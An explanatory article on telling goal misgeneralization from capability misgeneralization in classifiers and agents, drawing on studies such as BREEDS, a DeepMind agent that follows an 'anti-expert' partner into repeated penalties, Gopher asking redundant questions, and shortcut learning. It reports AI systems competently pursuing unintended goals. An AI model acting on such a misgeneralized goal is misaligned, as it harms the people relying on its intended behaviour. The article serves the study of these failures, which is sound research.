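# Whether failures on unseen subclasses are goal misgeneralization or capability misgeneralization

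## What are the two explanations of a failure on an unseen subclass?

Goal misgeneralization and capability misgeneralization are two explanations of why a machine-learning model fails on examples unlike its training data. In goal misgeneralization, the model still works well but follows a different rule from the one its designers wanted. In capability misgeneralization, the model lacks an ability the new examples require, which can produce exactly the same mistake.

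The problem is easiest to see in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Developers train it on examples labeled with the right category, adjusting the model until its answers match the labels. The label "dog" covers poodles, terriers, Dalmatians and a few hundred other breeds. Each breed is a subclass, a distinct kind of example within one label. The model only has to answer "dog" and never has to name the breed.

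The examples used to train a model make up the training distribution, and those it is given afterwards make up the test distribution. If every dog in the training pictures is a poodle or a terrier and a user then photographs a Dalmatian, the label "dog" still applies, but Dalmatians are an unseen subclass for this model. Subpopulation shift is a change between training and use in the subclasses present or their proportions.

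The Dalmatian example comes from *BREEDS* by Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), who measured how much such a shift reduces accuracy. They took ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and grouped its classes under broader labels such as "bear" or "fruit". They then split the subclasses of each broad label at random, trained models on one half and tested them on the other. Model accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. Human annotators saw training pictures from two unnamed groups and sorted new pictures between them, and their accuracy dropped only slightly when the new pictures showed unseen subclasses. On the same task, the best model was more accurate than the annotators on familiar subclasses but less accurate on unseen ones. So the pictures contain enough information for a person, at least, to get the answer right.

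Newer network designs still have the problem. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained five designs from scratch and found accuracy 29 to 40 points lower on unseen subclasses in most of their image collections. The drop was only 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist, a wildlife collection where training covered more than 3,000 species under 25 labels. Variety in training seems to matter a good deal, so a classifier trained only on poodles and terriers would do much worse on new breeds than one trained on many breeds. Real dogs are a mild case because the "dog" label in their ImageNet test had 117 subclasses in training, and the model's confidence on new breeds stayed in line with its accuracy.

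Developers can easily miss a failure of this kind. If Dalmatians make up two in every hundred dogs in the test pictures and the model gets all of them wrong, it can still score 98% on dogs. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gave the name hidden stratification to unrecognized subclasses in the data, whose poor results a good average can conceal. In one of its cases, a model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. This can happen even when the subclass appears in training, if it is unlabeled and too small to move the average much. The problem persists in medical imaging, partly because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes, the patient and scanner records available to developers often do not match the groups on which models fail.

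### Two accounts of one mistake

Suppose the classifier chooses between "dog" and "cat". The training dogs all had curly or wiry coats, the training cats were all smooth-haired, and it labels the Dalmatian a cat.

Perhaps the model learned to sort by coat. The designers intended it to label dogs as dogs whatever their coat, but sorting by coat gives the same answers on every training picture, so training did not penalize it. The two rules differ on a smooth-haired Dalmatian, which the coat rule labels a cat. On this explanation, the model could have recognized the dog but competently sorted by coat instead.

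Or perhaps the model cannot make out a dog under the spots. Training never required it to pick an animal's outline out of a high-contrast pattern, so the features it computes from the picture are muddled, and it happens to output "cat". The model may not be following any rule, about coats or anything else, that an observer could use to predict what it will do with the next Dalmatian.

The terms for these two explanations come from research on agents, which are systems that choose actions and are usually trained by reward (reinforcement learning). In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) drew an early distinction between an agent that breaks in a new situation and one that robustly achieves an objective other than the one its designers trained it for. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "capability misgeneralization" for an agent that acts incompetently outside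 its training distribution, and "goal misgeneralization" for one that competently advances an unintended goal. The standard illustration, also used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

"Goal" is an odd word to use for a dog classifier, and the formal definitions were written mostly with agents in mind. For now, "goal" can mean the rule for assigning the label. This doesn't require the network to contain the rule explicitly or to want anything.

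### One agent, both failures

A single agent can fail in both ways. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with an agent that other DeepMind researchers had built to study imitation. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent and its game in detail.

The agent moves through a simulated landscape of hills, obstacles and colored spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a cyclic order that is chosen at random at the start of each episode and hidden from the agent. Entering the correct next sphere gives a reward of +1, and entering a wrong one gives −1. With five spheres there are 4! = 24 possible cyclic orders, and the game rewards one of them and its reverse, so a blind guess succeeds one time in twelve.

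Trial and error is therefore an inefficient way to find the order. In training, the agent could instead follow a partner for part of the time. This partner was a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and then disappeared at some point. The designers rewarded the agent only for its own visits, not for following the partner, although an additional training signal pushed the network to keep track of where the partner was. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the route and carry on alone.

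Shah and colleagues then tested the agent under two changes. When they flipped its view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is capability misgeneralization, because the agent could no longer get around, which it must do to play the game.

The other test showed goal misgeneralization. The agent's view was normal, but its partner was an "anti-expert" that always headed for a wrong sphere. The agent crossed the terrain and avoided obstacles as ably as before, but it followed the anti-expert into repeated penalties. Its observations included the rewards it had received, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong. The designers would have wanted it to follow the partner to the first couple of spheres, notice the penalty, and start exploring for itself. Instead it kept following, and it scored far below the 0 or 1 it would usually have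 earned by doing nothing or moving at random.

In training, "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow your partner" had required almost the same moves. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw the same behavior in their own tests and call it unsurprising, because the agent had only met near-perfect experts. The anti-expert belonged to a subclass of partners that the agent had never seen. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the general condition, in which a proxy goal rewards much the same behavior as the true goal in most training situations but radically different behavior in some new ones.

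### What could tell the two apart

An observer can distinguish the two failures by watching the agent. If its capabilities fail, it might get stuck in a corner, whereas an agent with the wrong goal might move skillfully to the wrong place. A classifier outputs only a label, and both explanations predict that it will label the Dalmatian "cat", so we can't tell from the error alone which explanation is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the two kinds of failure are hard to disentangle when a model learns from labeled examples.

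A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen label, and high confidence is consistent with either explanation. Su and colleagues compared unseen subclasses with blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures that reduced the accuracy of one of their networks by the same amount. Corruption lowered the network's confidence by 17.3 points on average, while unseen subclasses lowered it by only 9.9. The researchers also measured how unfamiliar each picture was in terms of the network's internal features, and unseen subclasses scored as slightly *less* unfamiliar than seen ones. The network may be confident about a Dalmatian because it has a rule that covers Dalmatians, or because it fails to detect that anything is new.

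Two further questions do better.

- Could the model have got it right? Shah and colleagues offer a provisional standard: a model is capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to make it do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. If a few Dalmatian pictures and a slight adjustment fix the error, and do so far faster than fresh training would, the ability was probably there already.
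- Do its errors follow another rule? If the model goes by coat, other smooth-haired dogs should also come out as "cat", and a Selkirk Rex, a cat with a curly coat, should come out as "dog". An observer can write these predictions down before looking. If the errors are scattered instead, the coat story is wrong.

Following a rival rule consistently while having the ability that the intended rule needs points to goal misgeneralization, and the absence of both points to capability misgeneralization. One can also be present without the other. A network that cannot detect body shape might still sort animals by coat with perfect consistency, so it follows a rival rule but lacks the ability that the intended rule needs. The published definitions disagree on such cases.

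For the sphere-visiting agent, the answers to both questions are less obvious than the story suggests. There is little doubt that it follows a rule. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which either direction around the cycle earned the same reward, and in every cycle the agent completed, it went the way its partner had gone. Other agents can be similarly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one object at a time. They then offered the agents pairs of objects they had never had to choose between, and could predict the preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairs.

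It is less clear whether the agent could have done the intended task. It cannot solve the game when left alone from the start of an episode, so when the anti-expert misleads it from the first step, it may have no way of finding the correct order, however little it relies on its partner. A variant in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the preprint on the same agent, comes much closer than this better-known test to showing that the agent could have done the task. In the variant, the partner shows the correct route for 900 steps. If the partner then disappears, the agent continues correctly from memory, but if the partner stays and starts going wrong, the agent goes wrong with it. By that point the agent has evidently stored what it needs to score well, and it follows the partner anyway. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from plots of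 single episodes.

A third possibility is label error, where the training labels contradict the intended rule and the model learns the wrong answer from them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list poor label quality as a separate cause of subclass failure. Shah and colleagues leave one of their own examples undecided because human raters may have rewarded the behavior in question.

### Why the answer matters

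A competent model with the wrong rule can do more harm than one that breaks down. The agent with the flipped view was useless, while the agent with the anti-expert used its skill to collect penalties. Langosco and colleagues argue that, in general, an incapable agent can only cause accidents, whereas a capable one can steer toward arbitrarily bad outcomes. Mikulik concludes that for some systems, total confusion in a new situation would be better than competent pursuit of the wrong objective. The argument has less force for a plain classifier, since labeling a Dalmatian "cat" does the same harm under either explanation. But if the classifier goes by coat, its designers can expect errors on greyhounds and curly-haired cats too, and making it better at recognizing coats will only make it apply the wrong rule more reliably.

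## How are the two failures defined, and do the definitions fit a classifier?

Of the several definitions of goal misgeneralization, the one from Shah and colleagues is the easiest to apply to a classifier because it doesn't depend on rewards or actions. They treat any learned model as a function from inputs to outputs, which training selects from a large family because it scores well on the training data. If two functions score well in training but differ on new inputs, training may select either one, depending on the model's design and partly on chance, such as the random values a network starts from.

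The definition rests on two terms. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting, as already explained, if a little tuning is enough there compared with learning from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training on a few more examples. A model's behavior is *consistent with* a goal if the model already does the matching task well in that setting, without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when three things are true in the new setting:

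- The model is capable of whatever the intended goal requires.
- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues call it a capability failure when the model is not capable of pursuing the intended goal. A "goal" here is just an ability that the model displays without being tuned. The same behavior can be consistent with several goals.

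The account of capability follows *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes the code-writing model Codex. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could, so its output on one prompt was a poor guide to its ability. In the paper, an ability can be shown by tuning the model or, indirectly, by finding that the model can do another task that requires the ability.

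### The arithmetic example

Shah and colleagues applied their definition to Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as −3 − f + q. In each dialogue, the computer asks for the value of each unknown in turn, then gives the answer. The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

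Gopher coped with one or three unknowns, but it asked redundant questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8. The prompt stated the intended rule in its opening lines, which described a computer that handles "zero or more unknown variables".

Expressions without unknowns are an unseen subclass here, and Gopher's choice was close to a classifier's. The researchers measured the probability that it would continue with a question ("What's…") or with an answer ("The answer is…"). Its behavior was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question and then answering, but not with the intended goal of evaluating the expression with as few questions as possible.

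The evidence that Gopher was capable of the intended task is good but indirect. In all three published dialogues without unknowns, it got the sum right after asking a pointless question, so it could do the arithmetic. Given −1 + g, it asked only about g, so it could tell letters from numbers at least when a letter was present. This makes it less likely that it mistook the 6 for an unknown, which would be a failure of recognition. A more direct check would be to add one worked example without unknowns to the prompt and see whether the questions stop.

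This 2022 result comes from a model far weaker than current ones and is not evidence that current models ask such questions. It is useful because asking and adding are different abilities, and an observer can see the model do each.

### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for agents trained to maximize a reward function R. It occurs when an agent earns little of this reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function, R′.

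To make "appears to optimize" precise, they use a distinction from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. An observer can describe any system as a device, by listing which output it gives for each input, or as an agent, by stating what it optimizes. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the record of what the system encountered and did. Langosco and colleagues compute two probabilities for it:

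p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d), summed over possible devices d

The first line is the agent mixture. For each reward function R, it takes the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ and weights it by η_agt(R), the observer's prior probability of R. The device mixture does the same with fixed tables of responses. A policy, the agent's learned way of acting, undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. The observer can then infer which goal the policy has, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

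The researchers tested the formula on a 20-by-20 grid with two scripted policies. One took the shortest path to the goal's old location, and the other wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorized route. They reported each fit as a negative log probability, where lower is better. For the policy heading to the old location, the agent description scored 14.1 and the device description 30, and the probability that it was an agent was 0.9999. For the wanderer, the scores were 72 and 69, and the probability was about 0.07. So the formula sorts clear, hand-made cases correctly. As the researchers concede, it would be hard to use on a large trained network, because a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and the sums quickly become too large to compute.

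Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues do not require this. The network that sorts animals by coat earns a low score while competently doing something else, so its failure is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a capability failure, because the network cannot detect body shape.

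More recent definitions also leave the requirement out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) requires that the agent be optimal for the training objective on the training distributions, and that on the new distributions it be optimal for some other objective and do very badly on the original one. One of its examples is a classifier that is trained on a human engineer's verdicts to label code as correct or incorrect, and is then given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect. The classifier might have learned to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and these give different labels only on the new code. But if the classifier can't detect subtle flaws either, it still gives the engineer's answer every time, so it satisfies the definition even though its only fault is that it can't detect the flaws.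 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralization even more loosely, as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, which would cover most classifiers that rely on a shortcut.

The capability requirement seems worth keeping for subclass failures. Without it, the same term would cover both a network that detects body shape but ignores it and a network that can't detect body shape at all. Only the first has an ability that a small adjustment could bring out.

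### Why a classifier is an awkward case

Langosco and colleagues say that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of the environment's dynamics (how actions change the situation), and that its goal corresponds to the reward function. An agent can understand how walls, jumps and enemies work and still head for the wrong place. A classifier has no dynamics to understand, because whether it outputs "dog" or "cat" doesn't affect the next picture. Everything it has learned concerns which label goes with which input.

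They acknowledge the difficulty and illustrate it by asking whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The same wrong answer could have either of two explanations. The alteration may break the classifier's perception, which would be a bug, or it may add a faint pattern that accompanied the wrong label in training, in which case the classifier is responding competently to that pattern.

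The problem also arises if one applies their formula directly to a classifier. Suppose the environment shows one picture, the model outputs one label, and the episode ends. For any table that assigns a label to each picture, there is a reward function that gives 1 for following the table and 0 otherwise. An agent pursuing that reward, with occasional random slips, behaves exactly like a device that follows the table with the same slips. If the observer also gives each agent the same prior weight as its matching device, p_agt and p_dev are equal for every set of answers, so no classifier can meet the definition.

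The grid avoids this tie because a single goal square, together with the layout of the walls, implies a best move from every other square. An observer can therefore predict long journeys in detail using only a few hundred candidate goals. With single pictures, the observer can get detailed predictions from so few candidates only by using a prior that gives some rules more weight than others.

### Is there always another rule?

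Shah and colleagues' definition avoids the tie but faces a related objection. Any trained classifier can be described by a table listing the label it gives to every possible picture. If the task is to give each picture its label in the table, the classifier does it perfectly without tuning, so its behavior is consistent with "some other goal". This is true even of a network whose features represent Dalmatians very poorly. If reproducing the table counts as a goal, the requirement of another goal excludes nothing, and goal misgeneralization means only that the model fails and a little tuning would fix it.

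The definition from Friedl and colleagues is open to the same objection, because it places no limit on what the other objective may be. Their theorem about when goal misgeneralization can arise also requires the rival objective to recommend the same behavior as the intended one throughout training and to lead to very poor results somewhere else. But if a classifier got every training picture right and gets Dalmatians wrong, its table of answers meets both conditions.

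So the definitions need some restriction on rival goals. When choosing their examples, Shah and colleagues require "some non-trivial task" on which the model scores almost perfectly. This is the right idea, but they don't say what makes a task trivial. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead start by naming a true goal and a proxy goal. They then sort situations by whether the best behavior for the proxy is always the best for the true goal as well. Because the proxy is fixed from the start, nobody can bring in a table of answers afterwards as a rival goal. But their framework can't classify a failure for which nobody has proposed a proxy.

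Orseau and colleagues give the best general reply. They accept that every system fits both kinds of description and ask which one is simpler. In one version of their method, each extra bit needed to write a description down halves its prior probability. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks Go moves, can play at a high level just by reacting to the position. A mechanical description of it would have to list an enormous number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

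This comparison does exclude some systems from counting as agents. In one of the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid and turned whenever it met a wall. The device description scored 20.09 and the agent description 45.55, where lower is better, although someone might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. The candidate goals were four colored balloons, and none of them explained its path. When the triangle went straight to one of the balloons, the agent description scored better, with 11.31 against 18.16 for the device description.

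For a classifier, the equivalent comparison is between a short rule and a full list of the answers. Suppose a network labels 100 new animals as dogs or cats. Listing its answers takes 100 bits, one per animal. Suppose stating the coat rule takes 20 bits. If the rule matches 95 of the answers, recording the five exceptions takes about 33 more bits, and the total of 53 is far shorter than the list. If the rule matches only 60, recording the exceptions takes about 100 bits, and the total of 120 is longer than the list. The claim that the network sorts by coat can therefore turn out false, contrary to the objection.

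The weak point in this calculation is the 20 bits. The coat rule is short because English has a word for coat. A network might sort just as consistently by some statistical property of texture that has no name, and its answers would then look to a human like an arbitrary table. Orseau and colleagues accept that their result depends on the observer, which is why they call it a subjective probability. Finding a short rule is therefore good evidence of a rival goal, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there isn't any. Choosing between several short rules that all fit is a separate problem.

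### Can a classifier have the ability and not use it?

The other objection is that recognizing a Dalmatian as a dog is part of applying the concept "dog". On this view, a classifier that calls a Dalmatian a cat has an imperfect concept of dogs, and there is no further fact about whether its ability or its goal is at fault.

Even the standard examples with agents give the objection some support. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran past the coin might not recognize a coin in a new place, and they count this as goal misgeneralization. Yet their conference slides illustrate capability failure with an agent whose view they had corrupted by changing the contrast. Recognition may have failed in both cases, but the agent that ran past the coin still gets around the level competently. A classifier has no such movement to judge.

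An apparent preference can also result from how an agent perceives its input. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined agents that seemed to prefer an object's shape to its color. The apparent preference arose from which color channel of the image the network used to detect the object, and that channel was arbitrary. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about agents that propose targets for themselves and then evaluate them. To judge whether a target is worth pursuing, an agent must understand whether and how it could reach the target, which is a capability. Better judgment of targets therefore reduces both kinds of failure.

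These are good reasons to expect goals and abilities to be hard to separate, but they don't show that the two can never be separated. Shah and colleagues give a toy example where they can be separated clearly. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, by computing three features of each flight: its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and books the flight with the highest total. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and dislikes stops most. The assistant learned from two of her past choices, and in both she took the only non-stop flight. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, but an assistant with these weights books her expensive night flights.

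The assistant's failure is goal misgeneralization because it computes everything that Alice's preferences depend on but weights it wrongly. Changing three weights would fix it. If Alice instead wanted the trip with the fewest daytime flights, the failure would be capability misgeneralization, because the assistant has no feature that counts daytime flights and no setting of the weights would make it choose that trip.

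An image classifier can have the same structure. Its earlier layers compute features, and its last layer weighs them to produce a label. If the features encode body shape but the last layer gives it no weight, the network has an ability it doesn't use. If no layer encodes body shape, the network lacks the ability. The code classifier could likewise detect a subtle flaw and still output the label the engineer would have given. Real networks are messier than the flight assistant, and "quickly tuned" is a matter of degree, so some cases will fall in between. But the difference doesn't depend on how anyone defines "dog", and researchers can look for it, for instance by retraining a small part of the network.

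Shah and colleagues are less careful about this with real image classifiers. They list four from earlier studies, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. For all four, the only capability they name is "image feature detection", but their definition requires the capabilities that the *intended* goal needs. A network that detects rulers can detect some features, but it may not be able to detect the signs of a malignant tumor. Until someone checks, the ruler case satisfies Langosco and colleagues' informal description of goal misgeneralization but not necessarily Shah and colleagues' definition.

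Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, uses the same case to argue that the two failures are often hard to distinguish in practice. A system that has learned to associate rulers with malignancy will fail to predict malignancy in more varied pictures, so the wrong goal seems to come with a capability failure. This doesn't quite follow, because a system can do badly at a task it is able to do, and the ruler classifier's features might still contain the information needed for a correct diagnosis. But the two failures are still hard to distinguish in practice, since the poor predictions alone can't show which one occurred.

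Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, made a similar concession in an interview that Hadshar cites, saying that the two failures can be hard to tell apart and that "goal misgeneralization" is perhaps a shorthand. The known examples show behavior that generalizes in a coherent but unintended way, and the system might only be "following the wrong heuristic". This concession matters a great deal for an agent that people suspect of having its own aims, but hardly at all for a dog classifier, because the classifier's "goal" only ever meant a heuristic for assigning the label.

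## When do the training examples leave the label of a new subclass open?

A classifier can learn a rival rule only if that rule fits the training examples about as well as the intended one. When many rules fit equally well and disagree about new cases, the problem is underspecified. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a whole training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on examples from the training distribution that the developers held out for testing.

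One of D'Amour and colleagues' simplest examples is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. The two forecasts agree for weeks, but the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%. In their simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

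### Counting the rules that fit

A classifier is in the same position with unseen subclasses. Suppose the labels are "dog" and "cat", and training contained no Dalmatians, greyhounds or Selkirk Rexes. If a rule labels every training picture correctly, changing only its label for Dalmatians keeps it correct on all of them, because none shows a Dalmatian. The same is true of the other two breeds, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the three, and all eight agree with every training example.

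With k unseen subclasses and two labels, there are 2^k ways to assign a label to each subclass. In Entity-13, one of the BREEDS tasks, each label has ten unseen subclasses, so any two labels leave 2^20 assignments open, slightly more than a million. A single labeled Dalmatian would halve the number, but more pictures of poodles would not reduce it. The full count is higher than 2^k, which includes only rules that give a whole subclass the same label, because a rule could also label Dalmatians as dogs on grass and as cats on carpet.

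The argument assumes that the model can tell the subclasses apart and can represent every assignment. It doesn't imply that the assignments are equally likely. If they were, accuracy on unseen subclasses would be no better than guessing. Santurkar and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Living-17, where random guessing among 17 labels would be right about 6% of the time. The network correctly labeled 92% of pictures from seen subclasses and 58% from unseen ones, so something besides the labeled examples must have favored the intended assignment, though not reliably.

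### What decides between them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Every true string in training had properly nested brackets, as in (()), and every false one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could get every training answer right by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets. The two rules give different labels to strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, and training contained none of these.

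All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the familiar kinds. On the unseen kind, 66 gave the counting answer every time, 28 gave the nesting answer at least 90% of the time, and the rest fell in between. Depth made a large difference. Of the 66 models that always gave the counting answer, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also made a large difference. It pushed models with one or three layers toward counting and models with two layers toward nesting, so training doesn't always favor the "simpler" rule. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, and none of them learned to count. Chance mattered too, since some Transformers that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of their training examples, differed by more than 90 percentage points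 on the unseen strings.

Eighteen of the one-layer models instead called an unseen string true if it began with an opening bracket. That rule would have mislabeled half the false strings in training, so these models must have used another method on familiar strings and fallen back on the first bracket only for the new kind. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Ordinary training thus produced models that labeled familiar strings correctly and new ones by an arbitrary rule.

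The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, can also affect which rule the network learns when more than one fits the training examples. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, a popular method that rescales the adjustment for each weight separately. The training pictures showed either a handwritten 0 with a red patch in the corner or a 1 or 2 with a green patch. When the colors were swapped at test time, a network trained with SGD got 66.6% right and one trained with Adam got 86%, so the SGD network had relied more on the patch. Adam may not always have this advantage. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) points out that in another of Vasudeva and colleagues' tests, the core rule was easy to start learning because one input alone carried some information about the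 label, which is not true of every rule.

The training objective also affects how a classifier labels unseen subclasses. Most classifiers learn only to output a label, but a generative classifier learns what pictures with each label look like and picks the label that makes a new picture most probable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), generative classifiers trained from scratch on two BREEDS tasks did better on unseen subclasses than ordinary classifiers with the same accuracy on seen ones. The gain was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17.

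Many models also go through pretraining, a long period of general training before they are fine-tuned for a particular task. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compared 278 models whose pretraining differed only in the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Their final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning on the same task, their accuracy on a test of generalization ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and neither pretraining loss nor accuracy on familiar examples predicted which models would do well. Developers may be able to influence how a model generalizes through their choice of pretraining data. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a small preliminary trial in which researchers continued to train a 32-billion-parameter language model on text selected to encourage either pattern-matching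 or generalization. On the one test used, the model settled into the behavior the text was selected to encourage, whereas with randomly chosen text it kept switching between the two.

### What retraining can reveal

D'Amour and colleagues detected underspecification in realistic systems by comparing models whose training differed only by chance. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary ImageNet test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated pictures. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from training, a clear case of an unseen subclass. The copies varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of them had almost identical calibration (how well confidence matches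 accuracy) on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

Underspecification differs from structural failure, where the training data favor the wrong rule. One skin-lesion classifier relied on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things the picture didn't show, in which case the most accurate model on the training distribution would have to use the ink. Retraining such a model with another random seed should produce the same defect, whereas models retrained on an underspecified problem may each fail differently.

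If copies of a model label a new subclass differently, that is good evidence that the training data left the label open. Agreement between them is only weak evidence that the data settled it. All 60 one-layer Transformers that Li and colleagues trained with weight decay learned to count, although a rule based on nesting fitted the training strings just as well. The models' design and training settings led all of them to counting. One layer may not be enough to compute nesting at all, in which case the models counted because they lacked an ability, like the network that sorts by coat because it can't detect body shape.

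### Which shifts leave the rule open

Not every subpopulation shift involves an unseen subclass. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguish four basic types, which can occur together. They describe each input x by a core feature x_core, on which the label depends, and attributes a, such as coat or background. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label y into three factors:

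P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y)

The first factor measures how strongly the core feature indicates the label, and Yang and colleagues assume it is the same in training and in use. The middle factor measures how much the attribute adds once the core feature is known. The last factor is how common the label is.

Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the animal's body fits a dog and a cat equally well, which makes the left-hand factor 1. Suppose also that half the training animals were dogs, and that 90% of the dogs but only 10% of the cats had curly coats. If the blurred animal is curly, the middle factor for "dog" is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the probability of "dog" is 1 × 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. But if curly coats are equally common among the dogs and cats the model is used on, the correct probability is only 0.5.

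| Type of shift | What differs in training | Do the examples leave the label open? |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute accompanies one label far more often than it does in use | Only if it does so without exception |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer than in use | No |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than in use | No |
| Attribute generalization | Some attributes never appear | Yes |

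The last column follows from the counting argument, not from Yang and colleagues. Even a few Dalmatians labeled "dog" in training contradict a rule that calls Dalmatians cats. A model may still get Dalmatians wrong because the few examples had little influence on it, but the data specified the answer. In Waterbirds, a standard collection for studying spurious correlation, the smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, but these are enough to contradict a rule that sorts birds purely by background.

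The formula is undefined for an attribute that never appeared in training. No training animal combined a dog's body with a Dalmatian's spots, so the numerator and denominator of the middle fraction are both zero. Yang and colleagues classify Living-17 as a case of attribute generalization alone, and say that a model has to learn the core feature robustly to succeed there.

### Learning a shortcut without failing

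Training may favor a shortcut even when the spurious correlation has exceptions that count against it. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out exactly when this happens for a model with two yes-or-no features. The core feature has correlation γ with the label and matches it with probability (1 + γ)/2. The shortcut feature has correlation ρ with the label and matches it with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Only ρ changes between training and testing.

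In one of the cases that Li simulated, γ is 0.55 and ρ is 0.80 in training, so the core feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. With unlimited data, a standard linear classifier with a penalty on large weights follows the shortcut alone whenever ρ in training exceeds γ, as it does here. What happens next depends on the test data. The shortcut rule's error rate minus the core rule's is (γ − ρ_test)/2:

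- If ρ_test is −0.30, the shortcut is right only 35% of the time, which is 42.5 points worse than the core feature.
- If ρ_test is 0.70, the shortcut is right 85% of the time, which is 7.5 points *better* than the core feature.

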